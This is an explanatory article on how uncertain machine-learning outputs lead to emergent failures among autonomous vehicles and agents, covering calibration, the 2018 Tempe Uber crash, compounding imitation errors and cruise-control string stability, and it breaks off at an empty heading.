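# Emergent failures in systems of autonomous systems caused by uncertain machine-learning outputs

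## What are uncertain outputs, systems of autonomous systems and emergent failures?

Autonomous vehicles, warehouse robots and software agents act on the outputs of learned models, which are programs that engineers fit to data instead of writing rule by rule. Any of these outputs may be wrong. A machine working alone usually has some way to cope, such as slowing down or asking a human. But when many machines share a road, a task or a support service, the others have to deal with each machine's response, and the group can fail even though every machine behaves as its designers intended. Engineers call this an emergent failure.

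For example, two driverless cars might meet head-on in a street with parked cars along both sides and room for only one to pass. Each car's model predicts that the other is about equally likely to keep coming or give way, so each car stops for a moment, which is the careful thing to do. But a stationary car provides little evidence of what it will do next, so the predictions stay near even and neither car starts again. A queue forms behind them. Either car would have driven straight through if it had been alone on the street.

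An apparent example of this occurred in Austin, Texas, in October 2026, when robotaxis from Waymo, Amazon's Zoox and Tesla blocked one another on a narrow street. *First Robotaxi Triell* (Herger, 2026) calls it the first three-way showdown caught on film. According to the person filming, whose account appears in 凤凰网's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), the Waymo kept edging forward while the Tesla Cybercab reversed to make room and went back and forth several times without clearing the way. Austin had another standoff in early November, which *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) traces to a Waymo that had turned right into the wrong lane. None of these reports establishes what the cars' models computed, so either an uncertain forecast or a fixed rule about when a car may reverse could have produced the standoffs.

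### Why a learned output is uncertain

An output of a learned model is uncertain if it may be wrong, even when the model assigns it high confidence. The output can be a label, a position, a forecast, a plan or a piece of text.

Machine-learning outputs are uncertain partly because sensor measurements are noisy. Pinto (2023), in *Analysis and Design of Uncertain Cyber-Physical Systems*, describes a measurement as the true value plus a random term from causes such as heat in the sensor. Engineers call this randomness aleatoric uncertainty, and further training does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned. Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, define it as inadequacy in the models that a system uses to interpret the physical world. A detector trained on few examples of cyclists towing trailers will detect them poorly, and more examples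 would help.

Many of these gaps show up under distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those it is used in. Developers commonly measure accuracy on data held back from training. *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter, 2022) points out that this test assumes the outside world will resemble the training data, which it often does not. Driverless cars may now be causing such a shift for one another. Herger observes that their makers trained them to handle erratic human drivers, but they now encounter other robotaxis, which are erratic in a different way. This is a blogger's impression, not a measurement, but if he is right, every new fleet changes the conditions for the fleets already on the road, and every software update might do the same.

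A model may also lack any representation of what it is missing. Burton and McDermid call this ontological uncertainty, or "unknown unknowns", and hold that only measures outside the system can resolve it. A low confidence score cannot indicate something the model cannot represent.

*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) distinguishes uncertainty in the environment, in the observations, and in the technical system that interprets them. Uncertainty in the environment includes the unpredictable behaviour of others. So when uncertainty inside one autonomous car changes how that car moves, it becomes uncertainty in the environment of the cars around it.

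### Confidence and calibration

Many models attach a confidence between 0 and 1 to each output, but nothing in the way they compute it ensures that it equals the chance of the output being right. Suppose a model gives a shape at the roadside raw scores of 4 for "cyclist", 2 for "pedestrian" and 1 for "signpost". The softmax function, the usual last step, raises the constant *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives confidences of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Doubling the raw scores to 8, 4 and 2 would raise the confidence in "cyclist" to 0.98, even though the picture and the order of the labels stay the same.

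Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the actual frequency of being right. A model is calibrated if, for every confidence level *p*,

P(output correct | confidence = *p*) = *p*,

so that of the outputs given 80% confidence, 80% are correct. One can only find out by counting. Imagine 1,000 occasions on which a car's model reports "lane clear" with confidence 0.9, half of them by day and half by night. By day 490 of the 500 reports are right, by night 410. That makes 900 out of 1,000, so at this level the model is calibrated. It is also wrong on 18% of the night reports, nearly twice the rate that its score suggests.

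Suppose the operator then moves most of its service to the night, so that only 100 of the next 1,000 reports come from daytime. At the same rates, about 98 of those are right, along with 738 of the 900 at night, for a total of 836. Errors have risen from 100 to 164, although the model and its score of 0.9 are unchanged. A planner that accepts a one-in-ten chance of error now faces a chance of about one in six.

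A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still have no skill. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, one who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Calibration does provide a number that people can weigh. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* uses the economist Frank Knight's distinction between decisions under risk, where the probabilities are known, and decisions under uncertainty, where only the possible outcomes are known. Safety work tries to turn decisions under uncertainty into decisions under risk, but distribution shift can reverse this without anyone noticing.

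### Systems made of autonomous systems

An autonomous system is a machine or program that perceives, decides and acts without a human approving each step. A self-driving car, for example, might perceive a van twelve metres ahead, predict that it will stay where it is, plan to pull out, pass and pull in again, and then act through the steering and pedals. Pinto contrasts this with an ordinary controller, such as one that regulates the air in a building, whose designers know the physics and can bound the conditions in advance. An autonomous system has to work out for itself what its sensor readings mean, often through a learned model because nobody has an exact one, and it plans much further ahead, where forecasts are worse. Burton and McDermid avoid the word "autonomy" because it could suggest a machine that revises its own goals, which is a broader sense than the one used here.

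A group of such machines is a system of systems only if it meets further criteria. The standard account is Maier's *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems* (1998). Maier noted that the term, taken literally, would cover even a personal computer, whose parts are also systems, so he set two criteria. Operational independence means that the components can still do useful work when separated. Managerial independence means that they actually do run independently, at least partly for their own purposes. Later writers often credit him with five criteria, adding geographic spread, gradual evolution and emergent behaviour, but the 1998 paper uses only the two. It explicitly rejects geography as a criterion, because an air-defence network under a single command is the same kind of system whether it sits on one warship or covers hundreds of square miles.

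Maier also sorted systems of systems by who is in charge. In a directed system, a central manager runs it for a set purpose. In a collaborative system, the centre can set standards but cannot enforce them. A virtual system has neither a central manager nor an agreed purpose. IEEE's *Systems Of Systems* lists a fourth type, "acknowledged", with recognised objectives and limited authority.

A robotaxi fleet with one operator comes closest to the directed type. The cars are operationally independent, since any of them could finish its trip without the others. They have little managerial independence, because one firm buys, updates and dispatches them all. The firm can therefore correct a fault in every car at once, but cars running the same model also tend to produce uncertain outputs in the same situations. For example, many Waymo cars stopped when a blackout darkened San Francisco's traffic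 lights.

The mix of operators in Austin is a virtual system. Nobody manages Waymo's roughly 250 cars there together with those of Zoox and Tesla, and the three companies share no aim beyond getting through traffic under the same road rules. Maier held that when components are this independent, the interfaces between them are the architecture, because nothing else is left to design. In 1998 he described short-range roadside beacons that might also carry messages between vehicles, and he noted that they would need a single standard across a nation's roads. According to 凤凰网, the Austin cars could not communicate across brands, so the interface between brands was limited to what each car could make out of another's movements with its own sensors.

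Teams of language-model agents fit Maier's criteria less neatly. In a language-model agent, a large language model chooses actions and exchanges messages with tools or other agents. If a developer builds a planner, a coder and a reviewer for one job, the team hardly meets the managerial criterion, and the reviewer is of little use without work to review. Agents that belong to different firms and bargain with one another satisfy both criteria. The looser definition is enough here, so a system of autonomous systems means several autonomous systems, each able to operate alone, whose actions affect one another. Xing and Lin (2025), in *Looking Forward*, argue that such teams are a concern because each agent acts on its own goals and observations and none has a view of the whole, so the outcome can be harmful even when every agent behaves as intended. Their paper is a survey of open problems,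 so it supports the possibility of such harm but gives no estimate of how often it occurs.

### When a failure counts as emergent

An emergent failure is a harmful behaviour of the whole that depends on interaction between members and would not occur in any member alone. The computer scientist John Rushby has a compact way of showing how one can slip past careful engineers. In Rushby, in *On Emergent Misbehavior*, the engineers prove that components A and B together deliver a property P, and that A and C together deliver Q:

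A ‖ B ⊢ P and A ‖ C ⊢ Q.

Then all three run at once. Some behaviour of C disturbs the exchange between A and B, and P no longer holds:

A ‖ B ‖ C ⊬ P.

Suppose A and B are two cars that reliably sort out who passes first, and C is a delivery robot waiting at the kerb. Both cars are working correctly, and so is the robot with respect to Q, but nobody has checked the three together. Car A yields to the robot at the same moment that car B yields to A.

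A failure must meet three conditions to fall within this subject. First, an uncertain output of a learned model triggers it, and the correct output would not have. Second, the harm depends on interaction, in that one can trace a path from one member's action or message to another's behaviour. Third, cutting that path removes the harm. The second condition can hold without the third. For example, a false alarm in one car may make the car behind it brake on ice when that second car has already begun to skid. The alarm affects the second car's behaviour, but cutting the path between them would not prevent the harm.

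The interaction part has a simple form. Write *h*(S) for the harm that follows when only the members of the set S are present and everything else is as it was. For the two cars in the narrow street,

*h*({A}) = 0, *h*({B}) = 0, *h*({A, B}) > 0.

TechRadar's *Tesla Robotaxi crashes into bollards as Cybercab public testing looms* covers a crash in which a Tesla robotaxi went through a set of bollards. An uncertain output may well have been to blame, but the failure was immediate and needed only one car.

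A coordinated attack is harder to classify. If somebody sends the same forged signal to fifty delivery robots and all fifty stop, each would have stopped without the others. The attacker coordinated the stops, and the total harm is the sum of fifty separate harms. If the attacker fools one robot and the other forty-nine jam up by reacting to it, the interaction conditions hold and only the trigger is in dispute. The fooled robot's records may not be enough to settle that. *Increasingly-Autonomous CPS* (Hugues and Cancila, 2022) notes that an attacked sensor and a faulty one behave alike from the system's side. It seems best to treat such a case as an attack that works through the same mechanism as an emergent failure, since the remedy lies mostly in security.

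An ordinary traffic jam emerges from interaction between several cars, but with human drivers it involves no learned output. One driver brakes, the next brakes harder, and traffic stops although nothing blocks the road. No single car could cause this harm alone. Adding robotaxis does not by itself make the jam a failure caused by uncertain machine-learning outputs. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, reported that holiday gridlock in July 2026 kept Waymo cars idling until their batteries ran flat, after which they blocked traffic for hours. Many vehicles interacted in that failure, but empty batteries set it off.

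An incident can also look like an emergent failure without being one. In November 2026 a driver in San Francisco came upon twenty-three Waymos lined up behind a van. In *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos*, Herger (2026) attributes this to a double solid line that the cars would not cross. If so, a lane rule stopped them, not uncertainty, and any one of them would have been stuck there even without the others. The Austin standoffs are a better example because they required more than one car, but whether an uncertain output triggered them is an open question.

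### Is "emergent" just a word for "unforeseen"?

Rushby himself suspects that the word is "more glitter than substance". He observes that traffic jams look emergent until someone adds the rule that in heavy traffic a fast car cannot overtake a slow one and must brake. More refined models predict even the jams that have no visible cause. On this view, calling a behaviour emergent means only that nobody has explained it yet. Some definitions are open to this objection. Hugues and Cancila adopt one on which emergent properties are those missing from the original test specifications, so a failure would stop being emergent as soon as a tester wrote it down. Burton and McDermid's definition of a complex system has the same weakness, because it depends on what nobody could have predicted from the parts and their interactions.

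The definition by interaction avoids this problem. A phantom jam cannot happen to a single car on an empty road, even though physicists can explain such jams completely. Whether *h*({A}) is zero does not depend on what anyone foresaw. Investigators can check this by replaying the event in simulation with the other members removed or their messages blocked, and two investigators with different expectations should get the same answer. This definition is close to Burton and McDermid's term "systemic failure", which means a system-level failure caused by interactions among components or with the environment.

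Rushby's complaint still partly holds. Calling a failure emergent doesn't explain how it came about. Whether a failure counts as emergent also depends on where one draws the boundary of a member system. If a whole fleet is treated as one machine, its deadlocks become internal faults. A replay also needs the recorded data, which operators hold and outsiders mostly do not.

Two related uses of "emergent" cause confusion. In research on large language models, "emergent abilities" are skills that appear in larger models but not in smaller ones of the same kind, so no second system is needed. Tan and colleagues use "emergent behavior risk" both for novel behaviour that arises when learned systems such as autonomous vehicles interact and for novel behaviour that one system learns after its release. Their example of the second is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned racist talk from Twitter users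 within a day. Tay was a single system interacting with people, so it falls outside the definition used here.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea of emergent failure is older than driverless cars. The computer scientist Jeffrey Mogul named it in 2006 in *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems*, where he warned that unwanted emergent behaviour would become more common as software grew more complex, interconnected and widely distributed. According to Rushby, Mogul's examples came mostly from operating systems and networks, and concerned poor or unfair performance more than breakdown. In one example, which involves no learned model, network routers that should act independently become synchronized.

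Safety engineers reached a similar conclusion by studying accidents. Nancy Leveson of MIT argued that an accident can happen without any part breaking, although traditional analysis looks for a broken part. Components can, in her account, each meet their requirements and still interact in a way that violates a safety constraint, so safety depends on controlling the whole system. Hazard-analysis methods have been built on this idea. The 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, one of Rushby's examples, shows the pattern. The collision-avoidance equipment told one crew to climb, and a controller on the ground told the same crew to descend. They followed the controller into the path of the other aircraft. Leveson also defines harm broadly. In the version that Hugues and Cancila report, safety is freedom from losses that a system's stakeholders find unacceptable, which would include a blocked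 street where nobody is hurt.

Hugues and Cancila's own example, the 1979 Three Mile Island reactor accident, is a less pure case of emergent failure because parts did fail. A relief valve stuck open after receiving the command to close. But the control panel displayed the command rather than the valve's position, and the operators made wrong decisions based on it. The panel presented an inference (the valve was commanded to close, so it must be shut) as if it were an observation. Learned models now pass on inferences in this way many times a second.

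Burton and McDermid connect this tradition to machine learning. They argue that complexity in the system and its surroundings produces behaviour that developers cannot predict. This leaves uncertainty in the specification of safe behaviour, in the technical performance of the components, and in the argument that the whole system is safe enough to release. They add that technical uncertainty accumulates and can pass from sensing through understanding and deciding to acting, where it appears as seemingly random behaviour or a sudden change of mode. Their account is conceptual and covers learned components with specific tasks, not cars in which one network does everything from camera to steering. Within those limits, they trace the start of the problem to a single machine, before a second one is involved.

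## How does an uncertain output become a wrong action inside one autonomous system?

*The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps from sensing to acting in an autonomous system as a repeating cycle. The system's world model consists of its measurements, such as air pressure, and what it derives from them, such as altitude. The system uses this model to choose its actions. An action can therefore be wrong because the world model was wrong, or because the system chose badly from a correct one. McDermid and colleagues propose a separate safety analysis for each case.

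In many driverless cars, sensor data passes through a series of modules, each of which uses the previous one's output. A detector picks out objects in each camera image or laser scan. A tracker links detections of the same object over time and estimates its position and speed. A forecaster predicts where the object will go, a planner chooses a path for the car, and a controller turns the path into steering and braking.

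### How doubt disappears between modules

Suppose a pedestrian in dark clothes steps towards the road at night, and the detector gives a probability of 0.45 that the shape is a person. Its engineers have set it to report only objects with a probability of 0.5 or above, so it reports nothing. Every later module then works correctly on input that omits the pedestrian. The tracker and forecaster have nothing to track or predict. The planner plans for an empty road, just as it would have if the probability had been 0.0001, and the controller holds the car's speed.

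A threshold of 0.5 makes sense if a miss and a false alarm cost the same, but for the planner they do not. Let braking cost 1 unit and a collision 1,000, and assume that braking prevents the collision. If *p* is the probability that someone is there, driving on has an expected cost of 1,000*p*, so the car should brake whenever

1,000*p* > 1, that is, *p* > 0.001.

At a probability of 0.45, driving on has an expected loss of 450 units, while braking has a loss of 1. The detector's threshold is 500 times too high for this decision, and no later module can correct the error because the detector did not pass on the probability.

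Lowering the threshold to 0.001 would not solve the problem, because a detector may score thousands of patches in every image, and a car that braked for every patch above that threshold would hardly move. A better approach is to pass the score to the planner, which can choose responses between ignoring the shape and braking hard. If the shape is far away, the car can ease off and wait for the next few images, since waiting adds little risk. If it is close, the car has to brake at once. The right threshold therefore depends on speed and distance, but a detector with a fixed threshold does not adjust for either.

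Passing the score on helps only if the next module uses it correctly. For each image, a simple tracker might multiply its odds that a pedestrian is present by the confidence divided by one minus the confidence. For a confidence of 0.45 this ratio is 0.82, so each image counts slightly against there being a pedestrian. Ten such images multiply the odds by 0.13, so a tracker that started at even odds would put the chance of a pedestrian at 12%. Yet repeated scores of 0.45 may be strong evidence for a pedestrian. If the detector gives scores near 0.45 to one real pedestrian in five but to only one empty patch in a hundred, a single such score should multiply the odds by 20.

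Labels can lose uncertainty in the same way. A classifier that gives 0.40 to "bicycle", 0.35 to "pedestrian" and 0.25 to "vehicle" may pass on only "bicycle". A small change in the image can then switch the label, and the forecaster might predict a completely different path although the object has barely moved. Language-model agents have a similar problem when one sends another a guess as a plain statement.

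### The crash in Tempe

This kind of switching occurred before a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. An Uber test car, a Volvo fitted with the company's own automated driving system, struck a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the following sequence.

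| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | None |
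| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Braking suppressed for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Alarm, and a plan to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | – | – | Operator takes the wheel |

Uber's autonomous car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit a woman walking steadily across the road. Its sensors had tracked her for more than five seconds, but the software never predicted her path correctly. It based each prediction on the object's earlier positions and the usual goal for its label. A vehicle's usual goal, for example, was to continue along its lane. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions, even though the woman's movement was much less uncertain than her label. An object newly labelled "other" then had neither earlier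 positions nor a goal, so the software predicted that it would stay put. As a result, the software treated her as a series of new objects, each either standing still or moving along a lane. It never labelled her a "pedestrian" because Uber had not designed it to consider people crossing away from a crosswalk.

A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures shows that the car could have stopped in time if it had started braking when the label first changed to "bicycle", 2.6 seconds before impact. Uber's software limited braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³, so a car travelling at 44.6 mph needed about 42 metres to stop. The car was about 48 metres from the point of impact when the label changed, but little more than 20 metres away when the software recognised the emergency.

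Even then the car did not brake, because Uber had added the one-second suppression to keep false alarms from causing extreme manoeuvres. After that second, the software would brake as hard as its limit allowed, but only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm, begin to slow the car gradually, and rely on the operator to intervene. The operator was looking at the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, until about a second before the crash. Phone records showed that she was streaming a television show.

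The NTSB gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak safety management among the contributing factors. The changing labels were therefore one of several factors in the crash. Volvo's own emergency braking might have prevented it, but that system switched off whenever Uber's was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's history when the label changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when braking can only make the impact less severe. This was not an emergent failure, because only one autonomous system was involved, but few public records trace an uncertain output so closely from sensor to action.

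### How errors compound over time

A car's errors can also build up over time, because each action affects what the car will see next. This matters particularly for end-to-end models, in which one network turns camera images into a planned path, with no separate detector or tracker that could drop a confidence score. Developers usually start by training these models to imitate recordings of human drivers. People seldom let a car drift half out of its lane, so the recordings contain few examples of how to get back.

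Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let π be the learned policy, the rule that picks an action in each situation, and let π* be the expert's. Suppose that π errs at an average rate of ε per step in the situations the expert reaches, and that a step costs at most 1. Over *T* steps the total cost *J* satisfies

*J*(π) ≤ *J*(π*) + ε*T*².

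With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps, the bound allows an extra cost of 10, a hundred times the ε*T* = 0.1 one might expect. This can happen if all the errors fall on the first step, because an average of 0.001 over 100 steps then means a 10% chance of a mistake on that step. If that mistake takes the car somewhere it has never seen, and it gets all 100 steps wrong as a result, the expected cost is 0.1 × 100 = 10.

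This quadratic growth is a worst case. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, confirm that some problems reach it, but they also show when the growth is milder. If a policy has error rate ε in the situations its own actions lead to, and one wrong action adds at most *u* to the cost when the expert takes over afterwards, the extra cost is at most *u*ε*T*. With *u* = 3 in the example above, the bound is 0.3. *u* is small when a driver can correct a small swerve within a few steps, but on a cliff road it may be as large as *T*, which makes the growth quadratic again.

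To get a low error rate in those situations, Ross and colleagues introduced a training method called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The learner drives, an expert labels each situation it gets into with the right action, and developers add these examples to the data and retrain. After several rounds, the data include the learner's own typical mistakes and the actions that correct them.

Foster, Block and Misra, in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that pure imitation can also achieve linear growth if training penalises the model according to the probability it gave the expert's action, instead of counting wrong actions. Their proof assumes that the model can represent the expert, that it uses the same policy at every step, and that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, which human drivers do not. For experts whose choices vary, they found that quadratic growth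 can be unavoidable unless mistakes are recoverable in roughly the sense above.

Current driving models still show the effect. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them on 269 turns in three simulators built from real driving data. Four of the six have scores on a standard benchmark of single plans, each starting from a position the human driver had reached, and 86–95% of their plans for turns succeeded. When the six models had to drive the turns themselves, they completed 36% on average. Gao and colleagues measured the drift directly for one model, garage. Inside junctions, its plans left a one-metre corridor around the human path in 2–3% of frames when it started from the human driver's positions, and in 12% when it started from its own.

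A small heading error was enough to make some turns fail. When Gao and colleagues rotated the car by 4° at the entrance to the junction, three models failed between a fifth and a third of the turns they had otherwise completed. Shifting the car sideways by 5 cm made almost no difference. On straight roads, most of the models steered back after drifting, so their errors did not compound there.

Training a model on its own mistakes helps. Gao and colleagues took an open-source lane-keeping model that completed 19% of the turns in one simulator. Further training on driving logs raised this to 51%, and DAgger raised it to 76%. A version trained without the examples from the model's own driving scored 9 points lower. Human drivers completed every turn in the same simulator.

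*OPTED* (Da Col, Igl and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human expert with a second model that learned to drive from maps and object positions, which takes much less computation than learning from simulated camera images. This teacher then labelled the situations that two camera-based models got into. The camera-based models' driving scores rose from 26.5% to 41.8% and from 3.9% to 37.1%. But the first model's at-fault collision rate more than doubled, from 10.2% to 23.4%, while the second's fell. A better overall score can therefore hide an increase in errors that involve other road users.

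### What a planner can do with stated doubt

If modules pass on their uncertainty estimates, engineers need to know how good those estimates must be and whether using them improves the final action. *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline* (Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues, 2024) presents an analysis for each question. It applies the analyses to a driving pipeline, tested on recorded traffic from Boston and Singapore, and to a Boeing system that warns pilots before landing if a vehicle may be on the runway.

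Their first analysis starts from a requirement on the whole system, for instance that the cost *C* of its final action may exceed a limit *c* with a probability of less than α. It splits this probability according to how the upstream module's stated doubt relates to its actual error (*l*) and the type of situation (*z*):

Σ P(*C* > *c* | *l*, *z*) P(*l* | *z*) P(*z*) < α.

Engineers can estimate the first factor by running the later modules on recorded data, and the last factor from how common each situation is. The inequality then sets a limit on the middle factor, which describes the upstream module. This limit is half of a contract, the half that specifies what the upstream module must guarantee for the other modules to do their job.

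Suppose a planner produces a bad path in 1% of cases when the forecaster's stated doubt is about right and in 20% when the forecaster is confidently wrong. If the system may produce a bad path in at most 2% of cases, and *q* is the share of forecasts that are confidently wrong, then 0.01(1 − *q*) + 0.20*q* can be at most 0.02, which limits *q* to about 5%. If a more careful planner produced a bad path in only 5% of the confidently wrong cases, *q* could be as high as 25%.

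Deglurkar and colleagues found this pattern in the runway system, where a detector gives each possible vehicle a confidence score and a tracker decides whether the vehicle exists. They compared three trackers that use the scores. Poor calibration of the detector most affected the simplest tracker, which uses the ratio described earlier, confidence divided by one minus confidence. It had less effect on the other two, which compare the average and variation of recent scores with past data. How well calibrated a detector needs to be therefore depends on how the next module uses its scores.

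The second analysis measures how much input error a system can tolerate. Deglurkar and colleagues disturb the input by an amount ε, which here stands for a disturbance and not an error rate, and collect all the disturbances for which the average cost stays below the limit:

*S* = {ε : average cost with disturbance ε < *c*}.

The larger this set, the more robust the system. For the driving pipeline, they disturbed the nearest vehicle's last recorded acceleration and steering, which the forecaster uses to predict that vehicle's path. They compared a planner that ignores the forecast's uncertainty with two that use it. When uncertainty is high, the first of these two keeps further from the other vehicle, and the second relies less on the forecast and stays near the centre of its lane. They measured uncertainty either by the spread of the most likely forecast or by how uncertain the forecast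 was between different manoeuvres. The costs below are in hundredths, relative to a system given the other vehicle's true future path. Lower is better. The safety cost depends only on how close the car came to other vehicles.

| Planner and measure of doubt | Overall cost | Disturbances tolerated (overall) | Safety cost | Disturbances tolerated (safety) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores doubt | 1.44 | 9.2% | 0.46 | 3.6% |
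| Keeps away, spread | −0.76 | 0% | 0.38 | 3.6% |
| Keeps away, undecided | 2.90 | 8.4% | −2.63 | 7.3% |
| Keeps to lane, spread | −0.49 | 100% | 7.77 | 0% |
| Keeps to lane, undecided | −0.19 | 100% | 8.28 | 0% |

No planner was best on every measure. The lane-keeping planner drove well overall under every disturbance tested, but it came closer to other vehicles than the planner that ignored uncertainty. The planner that kept away was the safest when it used the forecaster's indecision as its measure of uncertainty, but it drove worse overall, a measure that includes leaving the lane centre and progressing less towards the goal. With the other measure of uncertainty, it drove better overall than the planner that ignored uncertainty, but it no longer tolerated disturbances.

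The runway trackers involved a similar trade-off. The score-based tracker that missed the fewest vehicles had a miss rate of 0.204, compared with 0.217 for a tracker that ignored the scores, but its false-alarm rate was higher, at 0.079 compared with 0.048. It also tolerated a smaller range of changes in image brightness. The simplest score-based tracker had a miss rate of 0.286, higher than that of the tracker that ignored the scores. Using uncertainty estimates can therefore be worse than ignoring them if the method is crude.

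Deglurkar and colleagues evaluated one pass through the pipeline at a time. The car's action did not change its next input, so their figures do not include compounding over time or the reactions of other drivers.

### When the machine is too unsure to continue

When no plan is good enough, the machine needs a fallback, such as slowing, stopping or asking a human. McDermid and colleagues argue that designers must plan for situations a system wasn't built for, including those where handing control to a human would be infeasible or unethical. A robotaxi with an empty driver's seat cannot hand control to anyone on board. The Tempe car had an operator, but she took the wheel only 0.02 seconds before impact.

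Stopping is usually a sensible fallback for the vehicle itself, because a stationary car does little damage, but a sudden stop can endanger the car behind. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. Human drivers get hit from behind too, and these counts do not show how many of the 25 followed unexpected braking. Still, the incidents gave Uber reason to take the cars behind into account.

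The braking example above left those cars out. Suppose a hard stop carries a one-in-200 chance of a rear-end crash that costs 400 units. This adds 2 units to the expected cost of braking and raises the threshold from 0.001 to 0.003. The car should still brake when the probability of a pedestrian is 0.45. But when another car is behind it, the car should drive on for the many faint detections between 0.001 and 0.003, even though its sensor readings of the pedestrian are the same.

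A vehicle's request for help can also affect the traffic around it. Many robotaxi operators employ remote staff to assist when a vehicle's software cannot determine how to proceed. The car may block the lane while it waits for a reply. Drivers behind it have to work out whether it is queueing, dropping off a passenger or stuck, and a driverless car has to do so with a learned model whose output is also uncertain. If that driverless car belongs to the same fleet and its model cannot classify the situation, it may stop and send its own request to the same staff.

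## When does an error grow as it passes from one system to the next?

When a driverless car brakes for a pedestrian who is not there, the car behind has to slow down just as it would if the pedestrian were real, and so does the one behind it. Whether the slowdown fades or grows into a traffic jam depends on how strongly each car responds. Engineers measure this by the gain, which is the size of the disturbance a system passes on divided by the size of the one it received. If one car slows by 5 mph and the next slows by 6 mph in response, the second car's gain is 1.2.

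Gains multiply along a line of cars, so if each car has gain *g*, a disturbance of size *d* becomes *g*ⁿ*d* after *n* cars. Ten followers with a gain of 0.9 reduce a 5 mph slowdown to 1.7 mph, while ten with a gain of 1.1 increase it to 13 mph. A passenger could hardly tell the two kinds of car apart, because the first follower slows by 4.5 mph in one line and 5.5 mph in the other.

### Why a follower slows more than its leader

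Adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the vehicle ahead, usually keeps a constant time gap, so the distance it leaves grows with speed. Suppose the follower keeps a one-second gap and the leader suddenly slows by 3 m/s. At the lower speed, the follower needs 3 metres less space. If it copies the slowdown one second late, it closes up by 3 metres and can stay at the new speed. If it is two seconds late, it closes up by 6 metres and must drive more slowly than the leader for a while to regain 3 metres. The next car then responds to this larger slowdown.

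A long delay or a short time gap can therefore push the gain above 1. Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025), in *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*, review tests of both. In one test of five cars from four manufacturers, cruise control took 1.7 to 2.5 seconds to react. The international standard for these systems provides for time gaps of 0.8 to 2.2 seconds, so the delay will often exceed the gap. Korbmacher and colleagues attribute the slow reactions to manufacturers' preference for a smooth ride. Keeping the same distance at every speed is worse, because any delay then makes the follower overshoot. Researchers ruled out this approach in the mid-1990s for cars that rely only on their own sensors.

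### The condition for string stability

A single number cannot fully describe a car's gain, because a car responds differently to slow and fast changes. Engineers therefore break a speed record into waves of different frequencies. The transfer function, Γ, gives for each frequency ω how large the follower's wave is compared with the leader's, and how far it lags behind. A line of identical cars is string stable, meaning that no disturbance grows from one car to the next, if

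|Γ(*j*ω)| ≤ 1 for every frequency ω.

The bars take the size of the wave and ignore the lag, which the imaginary unit *j* helps represent. For very slow changes the size is exactly 1, since the follower ends up at the leader's speed. For very fast changes it is close to 0, because a heavy car hardly responds to them. The dangerous waves are those in between, which last several seconds.

Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019), in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, apply this condition to a simple model of cruise control:

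acceleration = *k*₁(*s* − η − τ*v*) + *k*₂(*v*ₗ − *v*).

Here *s* is the distance to the leader, η the distance at standstill, τ the time gap, *v* the follower's speed and *v*ₗ the leader's. The first term corrects the distance and the second matches the speed. The transfer function is

Γ(*j*ω) = (*k*₁ + *j*ω*k*₂) / (*k*₁ − ω² + *j*ω(*k*₂ + *k*₁τ)),

and requiring its size to be at most 1 at every frequency reduces to

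*k*₁τ² + 2*k*₂τ ≥ 2.

In the worked example, *k*₁ and *k*₂ are both 0.5. With a time gap of 0.75 seconds, the left side is 1.03, so the line is unstable. With a gap of 3.2 seconds, it is 8.3, and the line is stable. The line becomes stable at a gap of about 1.24 seconds. At the short gap, the gain peaks at 1.11 for waves with a period of about 13 seconds, and nine followers would make such a wave 2.6 times as large. At the long gap, each follower cuts the same wave almost in half, but fewer cars fit on the road.

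For any positive *k*₁, *k*₂ and τ, a follower in this model settles down behind a leader driving at constant speed, which Korbmacher and colleagues call local stability. An engineer who tested one car this way would find nothing wrong, even if a line of such cars would amplify every slow wave.

### Tests on production cars

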